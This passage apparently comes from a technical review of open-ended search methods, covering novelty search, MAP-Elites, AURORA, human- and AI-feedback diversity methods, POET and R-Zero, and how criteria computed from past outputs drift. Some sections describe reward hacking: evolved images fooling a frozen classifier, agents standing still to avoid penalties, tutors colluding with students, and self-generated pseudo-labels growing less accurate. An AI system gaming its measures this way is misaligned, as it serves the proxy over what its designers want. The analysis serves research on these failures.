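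Doncieux and colleagues showed that the spreading depends on a criterion that keeps changing. They ran novelty search in the hard maze and on a simulated robotic arm that pushes a ball. Partway through, they saved the archive and population as a reference set and restarted from random candidates. The reference set kept updating in one condition and stayed frozen in the other. They generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each candidate and measured how much of the behaviour space the offspring reached and how evenly they covered it. Both measures dropped at the restart, then recovered quickly with the updating reference set but stayed low with the frozen one.

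If the archive in the line example stayed at {0, 1, 5} and the line ended at 6, an output at 6 would always score 3, the highest possible score. The population would gather there, with no selection pressure to leave. In this kind of search, a self-computed criterion can therefore keep the population moving, which a fixed copy of the same criterion cannot do.

Doncieux and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which novelty search produced candidates less able to generate varied offspring than those from fitness search. The experiments used walking robots and mazes with narrow corridors, where most mutations ruin a good solution. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that novelty search, because it constantly moves on, replaced good candidates before they could leave enough working offspring, whereas fitness search would have kept them.

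### When the archive is small or missing

Comparing each output with everything in a growing archive takes more and more computation, so designers often limit the archive's size. Lehman and Stanley tried this on the hard maze with a 250-entry archive in which each new entry replaced the oldest. All 40 runs succeeded, in about the same number of evaluations as with an unlimited archive.

A limit can still change what counts as new. Suppose the archive on the line has room for only two entries and now holds {5, 6}. An output at 0 scores 5.5, although the system has produced it before. With the full archive {0, 1, 5, 6} it would score 0.5. This is criterion drift, because people who had seen the whole history would recognise the output. The search may then go round in circles, earning a reward each time it returns to the same place. (Systems that evolve problems and solvers together can cycle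 too, for different reasons.)

*BR-NS* proposes saving the population from an early generation and rescoring it with the novelty function of each later generation. The population's average novelty should fall below its original value and stay there. If it rises again by more than a small margin, old behaviours are becoming new again.

The same paper replaces the archive with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights. The other is trained to match the first one's output on the behaviours the search produces, so a large mismatch suggests a behaviour it was not trained on. The computation needed to score a behaviour no longer grows with the history. But the record of past outputs is now the second network's weights, which later training can overwrite.

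It is less clear why an archive helps. Lehman and Stanley say it reduces backtracking, the return to regions the search has already visited. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, found a case where it helps by causing backtracking. In their toy problem, all possible behaviours lay along a flat spiral. Both the mutations and the straight-line distance measure favoured the outer end, and without an archive the population got stuck there.

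With an unlimited archive, the outer end of the spiral filled up and novelty scores there fell, so the population turned back towards the centre. It then moved outward and back in smaller and smaller swings until it had covered the whole spiral. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to cause a complete return, and reliable success required more than 1,000. The archive was correcting a bias in the distance measure, a part of the anchor that people had chosen badly. A size limit that is harmless in one task may remove that correction in another.

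Results from other tasks are mixed. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, reviewed earlier work and found no consensus on whether to use an archive. Some researchers had dropped it because they saw no gain in performance, while other comparisons found that methods with an archive reached higher fitness in fewer generations.

### Open spaces and minimal criteria

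Removing two outer walls from the hard maze cut novelty search's success from 39 of 40 runs to 5 of 100. The robot could now leave the maze and always finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction across the empty ground outside. The line has the same problem if it has no end. With an archive of {0, 1, 5, 6}, an output at 3, midway between 1 and 5, scores 2, while an output at 100 scores 94.5.

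The walls therefore accounted for much of the search's success, even though the novelty formula doesn't include them. They made it hard for a robot to do anything new without learning to get round them. Lehman and Stanley had relied on this from the start. Their main reason for thinking that a search for novelty would not meander forever was that the task itself limits what a robot can do. They later acknowledged that some tasks, such as classifying patterns, have no such natural limits.

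The objection is that most ambitious problems may resemble the open maze. Even that maze is bounded, since a robot can travel only so far before its time runs out, but covering the reachable space evenly is a weakness when nearly all of it is irrelevant to the task. Gomes and colleagues built test mazes that differ in how much of the space is relevant. About 30 per cent of the space in their version of the hard maze is irrelevant to reaching the goal, compared with 99.5 per cent in their open maze. If a search covered both evenly, about 70 robots in every 100 would finish somewhere relevant in the hard maze, compared with one in every 200 in the open maze.

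If novelty search will fail on a problem, that is no reason to expect fitness search to succeed. Fitness search solved the open version of Lehman and Stanley's maze in only 2 of 100 runs.

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley replied with minimal criteria novelty search, which adds a pass-or-fail test that a candidate has to meet before its novelty counts. They took the idea from natural evolution, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce to continue their lineages. In the open maze, the test might require a robot to finish inside the original outline, so the criterion would impose the limit that the missing walls had imposed. In their experiments on two mazes that year, the method found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or fitness search.

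One drawback of the test is that someone has to know the task well enough to write it. If the test is so strict that the whole first population fails, selection becomes random, so the designers may first have to evolve candidates that pass. The test can also discard stepping stones, the candidates that would have led to better ones. If the only good route ran outside the outline and back in, the test would reject every robot that had got halfway along it.

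Gomes and colleagues describe two variants that relax the minimal criterion. One sets the passing threshold from the fitness of the current population, so this criterion is also computed from the system's own outputs. The other keeps a separate population of failing candidates and rewards them for getting closer to passing.

A simpler approach is to reward both novelty and fitness, for example with a weighted sum. In comparisons that Gomes and colleagues cite, a weighted sum performed about as well as the moving pass mark. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty alone found solutions fastest in his experiment, while combining it with fitness gave more exact ones.

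That is consistent with Lehman and Stanley's acknowledgement that novelty search has no bias towards improving a solution once it has found one. It can continue long after a robot reaches the exit, producing robots that stop at slightly different points in the maze. Each is new according to the metric, but a person watching would soon lose interest. One response is to let that person choose which candidates reproduce. Another is to make each new candidate compete on quality with the earlier outputs it most resembles.

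## Quality-diversity search and measures learned from past outputs

In quality-diversity search, each new output competes with earlier outputs that resemble it. The criterion combines a fixed measure of quality, such as how fast a robot moves, with a rule that determines which earlier outputs the new one has to beat. Past outputs therefore affect whether a new output survives, but not its quality score.

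### Competing with neighbours

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, tried this on simulated creatures whose bodies evolve along with their controllers. Such experiments usually end with a single body plan, because selection favours whichever body is easiest to get moving. Lehman and Stanley wanted a single run to produce many kinds of body, each moving as well as its kind can.

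They described each creature by its height, its mass and its number of active joints, and they measured quality as the distance it travelled. Selection works as follows:

1. The system finds the 15 creatures whose bodies are most like the new one.
2. The average distance to those neighbours is the creature's novelty, as in ordinary novelty search.
3. The number of neighbours that travelled less far is its local competition score, from 0 to 15.
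4. Selection favours creatures that no other creature matches on both scores and beats on at least one. (A further score, for variety in the genes, counts in the same way.)

Suppose a tall creature travels 8 metres, farther than 12 of its neighbours, so it scores 12. If other tall creatures improve until only 3 of its neighbours travel less than 8 metres, its score drops to 3, although it moves exactly as before.

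The experiment compared four versions over 15 runs each. With novelty alone, the bodies were varied but could not move effectively. Adding competition on distance against the whole population produced the farthest travellers, but typical runs still converged on one body plan. With local competition, the best creature travelled about as far as under selection for distance alone, and the population covered the range of bodies much better. A single run could keep a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and two different quadrupeds. Local competition also did better when Lehman and Stanley divided the range of bodies into bins and compared the best creature in each bin with the best that any run had produced there. This version also judged genetic variety locally, so local competition on distance may not explain all of the improvement.

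### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the moving neighbourhood with a grid. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, needs a measure of quality and a few features chosen by the user, such as a robot's height and weight. Each combination of feature ranges is a cell, and each cell holds at most one output. After a random start, the algorithm repeats four steps:

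1. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the occupant.
2. It tests the copy and records its features and quality.
3. The features determine which cell the copy belongs to.
4. The copy takes the cell if the cell is empty or if the copy is better than the occupant, which the algorithm then discards.

Suppose four robots arrive in this order, with quality measured as speed in metres per second:

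| Robot | Cell | Speed | Speed to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short and light | 2.0 | None | A enters |
| B | Short and light | 1.2 | 2.0 | B is out |
| C | Tall and heavy | 0.5 | None | C enters |
| D | Tall and heavy | 0.8 | 0.5 | D replaces C |

Robot B is faster than robot D, but D survives because the robot already in its cell, C, was slower. C's speed stayed at 0.5 throughout, which was enough to keep its place in the cell until D arrived.

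The history therefore sets the mark to beat in each cell, and that mark can only rise. It does not change how the criterion ranks two robots from the same cell, since the faster one wins in every round. An agreement test on such pairs would find no drift. The speed measure could still be a poor stand-in for what people want, but it would be equally poor at the start and at the end. (If the measurements are noisy, a robot that was lucky once can hold its cell against better ones.)

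Mouret and Clune point out that local competition is less predictable. Early in a run, a creature's nearest neighbours may be nothing like it. The algorithm also compares local scores across the whole population, so a creature that beats its neighbours can lose out to creatures elsewhere that beat theirs by more. The search may concentrate on an empty region, fill it and move on. MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the filled cells and never empties a cell, so it doesn't cycle through the same regions.

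Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether a pattern appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid, and with better networks, than local competition, random sampling or ordinary evolution. It also found the best single network, even though ordinary evolution selected only for performance. This is probably because the task is deceptive. Many of the best networks had ancestors in distant parts of the grid, which an ordinary search would probably have discarded.

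### Learning the axes from the archive

Some methods learn the behaviour descriptor from past outputs instead of using features chosen by hand. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) did this for arcade-game spaceships in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*. They alternated between searching for new ships and training a network whose output defined what counted as different in the next search.

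Antoine Cully's AURORA, introduced in 2019, applied the idea to robots. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes and tests an improved version. AURORA uses an autoencoder, a neural network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a large input into a few numbers, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. Training reduces the error in the reconstruction, so the numbers come to capture whatever best distinguishes the inputs seen so far. AURORA uses these numbers as the descriptor.

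One of the test robots had six legs. A camera photographed it from above at the end of each trial, and the encoder usually reduced the image's 12,288 numbers to a ten-number descriptor. A new behaviour joined the archive if its descriptor was far enough from its nearest neighbour's, though quality also counted, as in other quality-diversity methods. AURORA trained the encoder further on everything in the archive after 10, 30, 60, 100 and 150 iterations, and at growing intervals after that.

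Each round of training changes what the ten numbers mean, so the old descriptors are no longer comparable with new ones. AURORA therefore has to keep the raw data and recompute the descriptor of every stored entry. Distances may also shrink or stretch, so a fixed threshold for "far enough" would not work. Grillotti and Cully adjust the threshold d at every iteration:

d ← d × (1 + K(n − N)),

where n is the number of entries in the archive, N is the target number and K sets the speed of adjustment. With N = 10,000, K = 0.0001 and 10,500 entries, the threshold rises by 5 per cent. So the system's past outputs determine both the axes and how large a difference has to be to count.

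AURORA also periodically empties the archive and tries to re-add every entry using the current distance threshold. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes the same procedure, performed at each retraining. Some entries may not get back in. Suppose three behaviours have descriptors 0, 1 and 3 on a single axis, and the threshold is 0.8, so all three fit. If retraining moves the descriptors to 0, 0.5 and 3, the first two are too close together and only one can return, even though the behaviours themselves haven't changed. If later retraining separates those two descriptors again, the lost behaviour stays lost unless the search happens to find it again.

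This also makes progress harder to measure. In MAP-Elites, the sum of the best qualities across all cells can never fall if measurements aren't noisy. With learned axes, the archive's total quality can drop because the encoder no longer separates two good behaviours, or rise because it has stretched a region and made room for more entries.

### How learned axes compare with hand-made ones

Grillotti and Cully ran AURORA 20 times on each of three simulated tasks: a maze, the six-legged robot, and an arm that pushes an air-hockey puck. The hand-made descriptor was the final position of the robot or puck. The researchers divided the possible final positions into a grid of 1,600 squares and counted how many the archive had reached. AURORA did not use this grid, so the count was an outside check on the learned axes.

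Its coverage came close to that of the same method with the hand-made descriptor on all three tasks. Grillotti and Cully attribute this to the raw data, which always contained enough information to work out the final position. On the six-legged robot, however, plain novelty search with the hand-made descriptor covered substantially more than either version.

The learned descriptor also captured differences that the hand-made one ignored. Some six-legged robots learned to roll onto their backs. In air hockey, pucks that stopped in the same place had taken a wider variety of routes. Quality was lower for each final position because AURORA used part of its archive to store different routes. Whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone wants varied routes, which the autoencoder can't determine.

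Other researchers also found little loss from learned axes. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) compared AURORA with MAP-Elites on several training and adaptation tasks and reported very little difference in performance. When the same researchers added AURORA's learned descriptor to a stronger variant of MAP-Elites, the resulting robots adapted better to changes in gravity and to most levels of leg damage.

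These results mostly concern the archive, but Grillotti and Cully also examined the learned axes directly, in runs where the encoder produced only two numbers. Positions in the learned space generally corresponded to positions in the real one, but in the maze some robots that finished side by side had descriptors that were far apart. A new encoder trained on the same final archive produced a more orderly map. The original encoder's faults therefore came partly from the order in which the search had discovered the maze, so two systems with identical archives could rate the similarity of the same behaviours differently.

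Coverage fell sharply under some settings. When AURORA refilled its archive every 500 iterations instead of every 10, the threshold could climb for a long time while the archive was too full, and the next refill then threw out too many entries. Retraining the encoder too rarely also reduced coverage, because each update changed the descriptors more. In an earlier version that estimated the threshold from the volume the descriptors occupied, the air-hockey archive shrank to almost nothing when descriptors had more than four numbers.

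One variant, which came closer to runaway, chose parents whose data the autoencoder reconstructed worst, on the theory that a badly reconstructed behaviour is a surprising one. This sped up the early search, but on the six-legged robot coverage dropped significantly after 5,000 iterations. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive filled with unusual behaviours, which made the autoencoder perform worse. If so, the selection rule was damaging the network it relied on, and a worse network would have made more behaviours look surprising. They did not test this explanation separately.

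### Asking people or models what counts as different

An autoencoder keeps whatever varies most in the current archive, which may not be what people care about. In a set of chair designs, for instance, the fabric pattern might account for most of the pixel differences between the images, while a furniture maker wants chairs of different shapes. One response is to steer the search back towards useful behaviours, as *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) proposes for AURORA. Another is to learn the axes from human judgements.

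Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show a person three outputs and ask which of the second and third is more like the first. Their method, QDHF, then trains a projection that places outputs in a space of a few dimensions. If the person says that the second output is more similar, the training loss is

max(0, m + D(1,2) − D(1,3)),

where D is the distance between two outputs in that space and m is a margin. Say m is 0.5, and the projection puts the second chair 2 units from the first and the third chair 1 unit away. The loss is 1.5. It reaches zero once the third chair is at least 0.5 units farther from the first than the second chair is.

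People first judge random outputs, which are mostly poor. Axes that separate bad chairs may be useless for separating good ones, so QDHF collects new judgements during the search on samples from the growing archive. It then adjusts the projection and restarts the search from the current outputs. The training loss includes both old and new judgements. Past outputs still influence the axes because they determine which comparisons people see, but people supply the answers. In terms of Lande's model, these judgements anchor the preference.

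Ding and colleagues found that QDHF beat methods that learn axes without feedback, and matched hand-made axes on standard robot tasks. In a text-to-image task it produced more varied pictures, and people in user studies preferred them. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reached a similar result with a related method, whose descriptors fitted human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone. Both methods can correct the axes only for differences that someone has been asked about, so they may describe a new kind of output badly until people have compared some examples.

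Human judgements take time, and Ding and colleagues note that an AI system could answer the same questions. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduces QDAIF, a method that keeps an archive of texts such as opinions and short stories. A language model writes variations on them and rates the results for quality and for the trait that decides where a text belongs, such as a story's genre or type of ending. If the rating model and its instructions stay the same, the archive's axes can't drift as AURORA's can, but the model's misjudgements affect both the quality ratings and the placement of texts.

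To check the ratings, people read the texts without knowing which method had produced them, scored their quality and chose the best-fitting label. The readers were the paper's co-authors and selected colleagues. They may share assumptions about what makes a text good, so agreement among outside readers would be stronger evidence.

### Images that satisfy the measure and mean nothing

A learned measure of quality can fail badly even if it never changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran MAP-Elites using an image classifier to score images. The classifier had been trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes, such as "starfish" and "baseball". Each class had one cell, and an image's quality was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that class. A new image could replace the current one in any cell where it scored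 higher.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. Most of what evolved was unrecognisable, and the classifier was often nearly certain about it. The results depended on how the system drew:

| Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, drawn pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photograph classes, drawn pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photograph classes, drawn as regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

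The classifier scored the regular patterns about as highly as it scores real photographs. Many of the images contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching for a baseball, often repeated across the picture. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier learns what separates one class from the others, so an image with only those distinguishing marks can score well even if it lacks the rest of a baseball's appearance.

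This is reward hacking, since the classifier was frozen. The archive may even have hidden the problem, because the search had considerable success by its own measures of quality and diversity. The archive held high-scoring images for most of the classes, and they varied widely, although closely related classes often had similar images.

Averaging the predictions of three different classifiers helped only partly. After 4,000 generations, evolution still found fooling images that scored at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

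Nguyen and colleagues also changed the criterion in response to its failures. They put the evolved images in a new class for fakes, retrained the classifier and evolved images against the new version. For digits, 15 rounds made no difference, although fakes made up a quarter of the training images by the end. For photographs, one round cut the classifier's median confidence in the evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent.

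However, when Nguyen and colleagues showed the retrained photograph classifier 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on a website using the same drawing method, it put 45 of them in the class for fakes. Retraining had made it better at rejecting meaningless patterns but also, it seems, worse at accepting meaningful ones drawn in the same style. An agreement test containing only evolved nonsense and photographs would have missed the second change.

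### Innovation Engines

The same combination of search and classifier can also produce things that people recognise and like. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called it an Innovation Engine, and a university art show accepted some of its images and gave them an award. Lehman, Risi and Clune extended it to 3D objects in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. Their system renders each object from six angles and multiplies the classifier's six confidence scores, so an object that looks right from only one side scores poorly.

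In a survey, 23 people ranked three images by how closely they resembled a named category. The classifier was highly confident that the first image belonged to the category, moderately confident about the second, and assigned the third to a different category. People's rankings generally followed the classifier's, and the third image never ranked first overall on any of the 20 questions. But people only compared the images with each other, so an image could rank first without looking much like the real thing.

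The classifier also seemed to rely on context. Letting the background colour evolve raised its confidence significantly, and Lehman and colleagues suggest that it may recognise a fish only against a blue background. When an evolved hammerhead shark was printed in sandstone and photographed, the classifier labelled it a hammer.

The classifier's fixed list of categories determines what the engine treats as interesting. The engine can evolve a better starfish, but it has no cell for a kind of object missing from the list. Lehman and colleagues suggest that future engines could, like DeLeNoX, learn their own categories as they run, which would also allow those categories to drift.

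## Problems and solvers that evolve together: POET and its successors

In novelty search and quality-diversity search, past outputs determine what a new output has to beat, but the task stays the same. For example, a robot evolving in one maze never faces another. Co-evolution also changes the task, by evolving problems alongside solvers, or players alongside opponents, and scoring each side against the other. The problems can get harder as the solvers improve, so nobody has to design a series of them in advance.

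The drawback is that a score now depends on what else is in the system. A chess player who wins every game may be very strong or may have faced only weak opponents.

### How co-evolution fails

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied this problem with games simple enough for an observer to see how good each player really is. Each player is a number or a short list of numbers, and higher numbers are better.

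In the simplest game, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Two populations play each other, and a player's score is the share of its matches it wins. If one population ranges from 30 to 40 and the other from 35 to 45, a 39 wins more often than a 33, so selection favours higher numbers and both populations climb.

Now suppose the second population gets ahead and ranges from 60 to 70. Its members win every match against the first population. All members of a population then have the same score, so selection can't favor the better ones. This failure is called disengagement. If mutations lower the numbers more often than they raise them, both populations get worse, but the second keeps its perfect record until the two ranges overlap again.

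Another game produces cycling. Each player has two numbers, and a match compares only the one on which the players differ least. In the table, every player beats the one in the row above:

| Player | Why it beats the player above | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | | 9 |
| (1, 6) | 6 is more than 5 | 7 |
| (2, 4) | 2 is more than 1 | 6 |
| (0, 5) | 5 is more than 4 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 1 is more than 0 | 4 |

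A population that followed this path would win at every step and lose more than half its total. The original (4, 5) would beat the final (1, 3), but it would no longer be in the population. It would also beat (2, 4), so the first three players form a loop like rock, paper and scissors. The total falls because, when each player leads on one number, the player with the smaller lead wins, and that player has the lower total.

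The remaining game compares players on the number where they differ most. If opponents vary widely on their first number and hardly at all on their second, nearly every match depends on the first. A mutation that lowers the second number then rarely changes a result, so players can specialise in one skill and lose the other.

Real games have cycles too. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compare games such as Go and StarCraft II to a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the number of cycles among players of that strength. A population can therefore cycle through strategies without getting stronger overall.

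Co-evolution can also settle into a mediocre stable state, in which both sides do well by their own scores but neither learns much. When Sklar, Blair and Pollack designed software tutors that would learn from their human students while teaching them, they warned that the two sides might collude in this way. For example, if a tutor earns points whenever a student answers correctly, it can keep asking the same easy question, and the student has no reason to object.

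*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces many of these failures to co-evolving populations lacking a reference for evaluation that is stable but also keeps improving. A fixed set of opponents would be stable, but the players would eventually have nothing left to learn from it.

### Pass marks instead of victories

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes Brant and Stanley's minimal criterion coevolution (2017), which evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. The method doesn't reward either population for defeating the other. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it, so impossible mazes leave no offspring.

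In Brant and Stanley's experiment, the mazes became more complex and the networks continued to solve them, without any archive or behaviour descriptor. But once a network has solved a maze, it gains nothing by solving it better. Wang and colleagues also point out that the method discards any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little training. Complexity can grow only when a random change produces a harder maze that a current network can already solve.

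### How POET works

POET keeps the idea of a pass mark and adds training. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that walks across obstacle courses. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the robot. The system starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. **Mutation.** POET picks courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200 and makes altered copies, perhaps with taller stumps or wider gaps.
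2. **Minimal criterion.** Each new course starts with its parent's agent. POET discards the course if this agent scores below 50 or above 300.
3. **Novelty.** Among the courses that remain, POET gives priority to those least like existing and retired courses. When the population is full, the oldest courses retire to an archive.
4. **Training.** POET tries many slightly different versions of each agent's network on its own course, then shifts the network towards the versions that scored well.
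5. **Transfer.** POET tries agents on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The agent earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors heavily. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if the agent reached the end with a score of at least 230.

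The minimal criterion guards against disengagement by excluding courses on which the agent fails completely. Neither it nor the novelty ranking directly rewards difficulty, but the ranking makes a mediocre stable state less likely because the number of different easy courses is limited.

### Did the agents need POET's curriculum?

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained agents on each one alone, using the same method, in five separate runs. The best scores were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on the one with rough ground and 13.6 on the one with tall stumps, far below the 230 needed to count as solved. Many agents learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling.

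The POET paper also compared POET with a curriculum built by hand. The curriculum started with flat ground and made the obstacles harder, moving towards the target course each time the agent scored 200. It was given as much computation as POET had used to solve the same target, including the computation used on the target's ancestors. Agents trained this way often solved the easier targets but failed on the harder ones. The hardest targets combined gaps at least twice as wide as those in a standard difficult version of the task, stumps at least 1.2 times as high and ground at least 4.5 times as rough.

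Transfer explains much of the difference. When Wang and colleagues turned it off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. A copy began training on a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up. POET then moved the standing agent back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The crouching agent scored 309 after the same amount of training. A curriculum that only moves towards harder courses would not have produced this improvement.

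These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. They are good evidence that the route mattered for those courses, but they don't show how likely POET is to solve a course that someone else chooses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target.

### Enhanced POET measures novelty with its own agents

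The original POET measured the difference between two courses by the hand-picked numbers that generated them, such as stump height, which tied the measure to one kind of problem. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a measure based on how agents perform. Two courses count as different if the agents rank differently on them.

The system tests every current and archived agent on a course and clips very high and very low scores, so that differences among complete failures or easy successes don't count. It then converts the scores to ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. For three agents, the results might be:

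| Course | Scores of agents A, B and C | Normalised ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290, 250, 100 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle hills | 270, 230, 80 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Stumps | 60, 120, 200 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. Flat ground and gentle hills are 0 apart because the agents rank in the same order on both, even though the courses look different and the scores differ. Flat ground and stumps are √2 (about 1.41) apart. Agent C might walk with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

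The measure of novelty is therefore computed from the system's own agents. If a new agent D did best on hills and worst on flat ground, the distance between those two courses would no longer be 0, even though neither course had changed. The measure can also miss a difference that matters to people. If every agent fails completely on both ice and deep sand, clipping gives them all the same score, and the distance between the two surfaces is 0 until some agent learns to cross one of them.

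On the original kind of course, the new measure produced the same diversity and difficulty as the hand-made one but needed about 82 per cent more computation. But it also works with courses not described in terms of stumps and gaps. Enhanced POET uses small evolving neural networks to generate courses. Each network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The networks start simple and can grow, so the landscapes can become much more varied.

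Wang and colleagues repeated the earlier comparisons on 15 of these landscapes, taken from early, middle and late stages of five runs. They used two training methods, applying each both directly to the target landscape and through a hand-made curriculum that gradually changed flat ground into the target. These controls could solve early landscapes but did far worse than POET on middle and late ones.

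### Counting new challenges with ANNECS

In a system that invents its own problems, average score is a poor measure of progress, since it can fall because the problems got harder. Wang and colleagues proposed the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When it appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
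- Some agent eventually solves it.

If POET creates 100 courses, of which 30 are easy for some archived agent, 20 are hopeless and 10 look promising but never get solved, ANNECS rises by the remaining 40. Returning to old challenges doesn't raise it, because an archived agent will find them easy, and producing impossible ones doesn't raise it either.

With the original POET, ANNECS levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues blame the course generator, which could produce only a limited range of obstacles. With Enhanced POET, the count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve, and expect that even Enhanced POET will eventually run out of new landscapes.

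ANNECS is computed from the system's own agents, so it measures whether challenges are new to them. The count could rise even if a run produced increasingly strange terrain that was of no use to anyone. People would still have to look at the courses and decide whether the skills were useful, as Wang and colleagues did when they argued that the agents had learned meaningful ways of walking.

### What POET can and can't change

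| Part of the system | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|
| Physics and the robot's body | Designers, in advance |
| Reward for walking | Designers, in advance |
| Score limits for the minimal criterion | Designers, in advance |
| How a course is encoded, and so which courses are possible | Designers, in advance |
| Which courses exist at a given time | The system |
| How hard a course can be and still meet the criterion | The current agents, through their scores |
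| Which courses count as different | Designers in the original version; past and present agents in Enhanced POET |

The reward for walking is an anchor. POET can lead its agents onto useless terrain, but it can't start rewarding them for falling over.

The SAFE algorithm reverses this arrangement. The maze stays fixed, and the scoring rules evolve alongside the robots. Each rule consists of two weights, a and b, between 0 and 1, and gives a robot the score

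a / (distance to the exit) + b × (novelty).

Each robot's fitness is the highest score it gets from any rule in the population.

SAFE also needs a way to score the rules. Sipper and colleagues first tried favouring rules whose scores closely followed the robots' distance from the exit, but this brought back the dead ends that a distance score causes. They then scored each rule by its novelty, meaning how far its two weights were from those of other rules. A rule's chance of reproducing no longer depended on whether it helped any robot reach the exit.

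In 500 runs per method, SAFE solved the easier of two mazes 328 times and the harder one 17 times. Novelty search solved them 322 and 10 times, and a search using only distance solved neither. But when Sipper and colleagues fixed both weights at 0.5, the search did about as well as SAFE, with 307 and 17 successes.

The formula suggests why evolving the rules made so little difference. Neither term can be negative, so the highest score always comes from a rule with large weights, whatever the robot has done. Novelty also usually adds much more to the score than distance does. For example, a robot that stops 20 squares from the exit and an average of 2 squares from its nearest neighbours scores 0.05a + 2b. SAFE therefore probably ranked most robots by novelty, using rules with b close to 1. In the successful runs, b averaged 0.99 on the easier maze and 0.98 on the harder one. Weights of 0.5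 and 0.5 give the same ranking as 1 and 1, so the fixed rule should do about as well.

### R-Zero writes its own questions and answers

Language models can write problems as well as solve them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
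2. Training rewards the challenger for questions that split the solver's answers. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for writing similar questions.
3. The trained challenger writes 8,000 new questions. R-Zero keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these questions, using its own most common answer to each as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.

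A question scores 1 before the penalty if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The band serves much the same purpose as POET's minimal criterion. But R-Zero never checks whether an answer is right, while POET's simulator measures how far a robot walked.

The training still worked for a while. After three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters had gained about 6.5 points on average across a set of mathematics benchmarks. It also improved on tests of general reasoning, although it had been trained only on mathematics.

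The pseudo-labels, however, became less accurate. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79 to 69 to 63 per cent.

Harder questions seem to account for much of that fall. The solver from the first round scored 59 per cent on the first set of questions and 47 per cent on the third. Solvers from the second and third rounds scored 57 and 61 per cent on the first set, so the solver had not become noticeably worse at those questions. A test for criterion drift on fixed questions might therefore have found nothing at this stage, even though the labels used in training were getting worse as the challenger moved to questions on which the solver's majority answer was less reliable.

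Huang and colleagues also ran a fourth round, with a Gemini model as the reference. They compared R-Zero with a version in which one model both wrote and answered the questions:

| Round | Benchmark average, two models | Correct pseudo-labels, two models | Benchmark average, one model | Correct pseudo-labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
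| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
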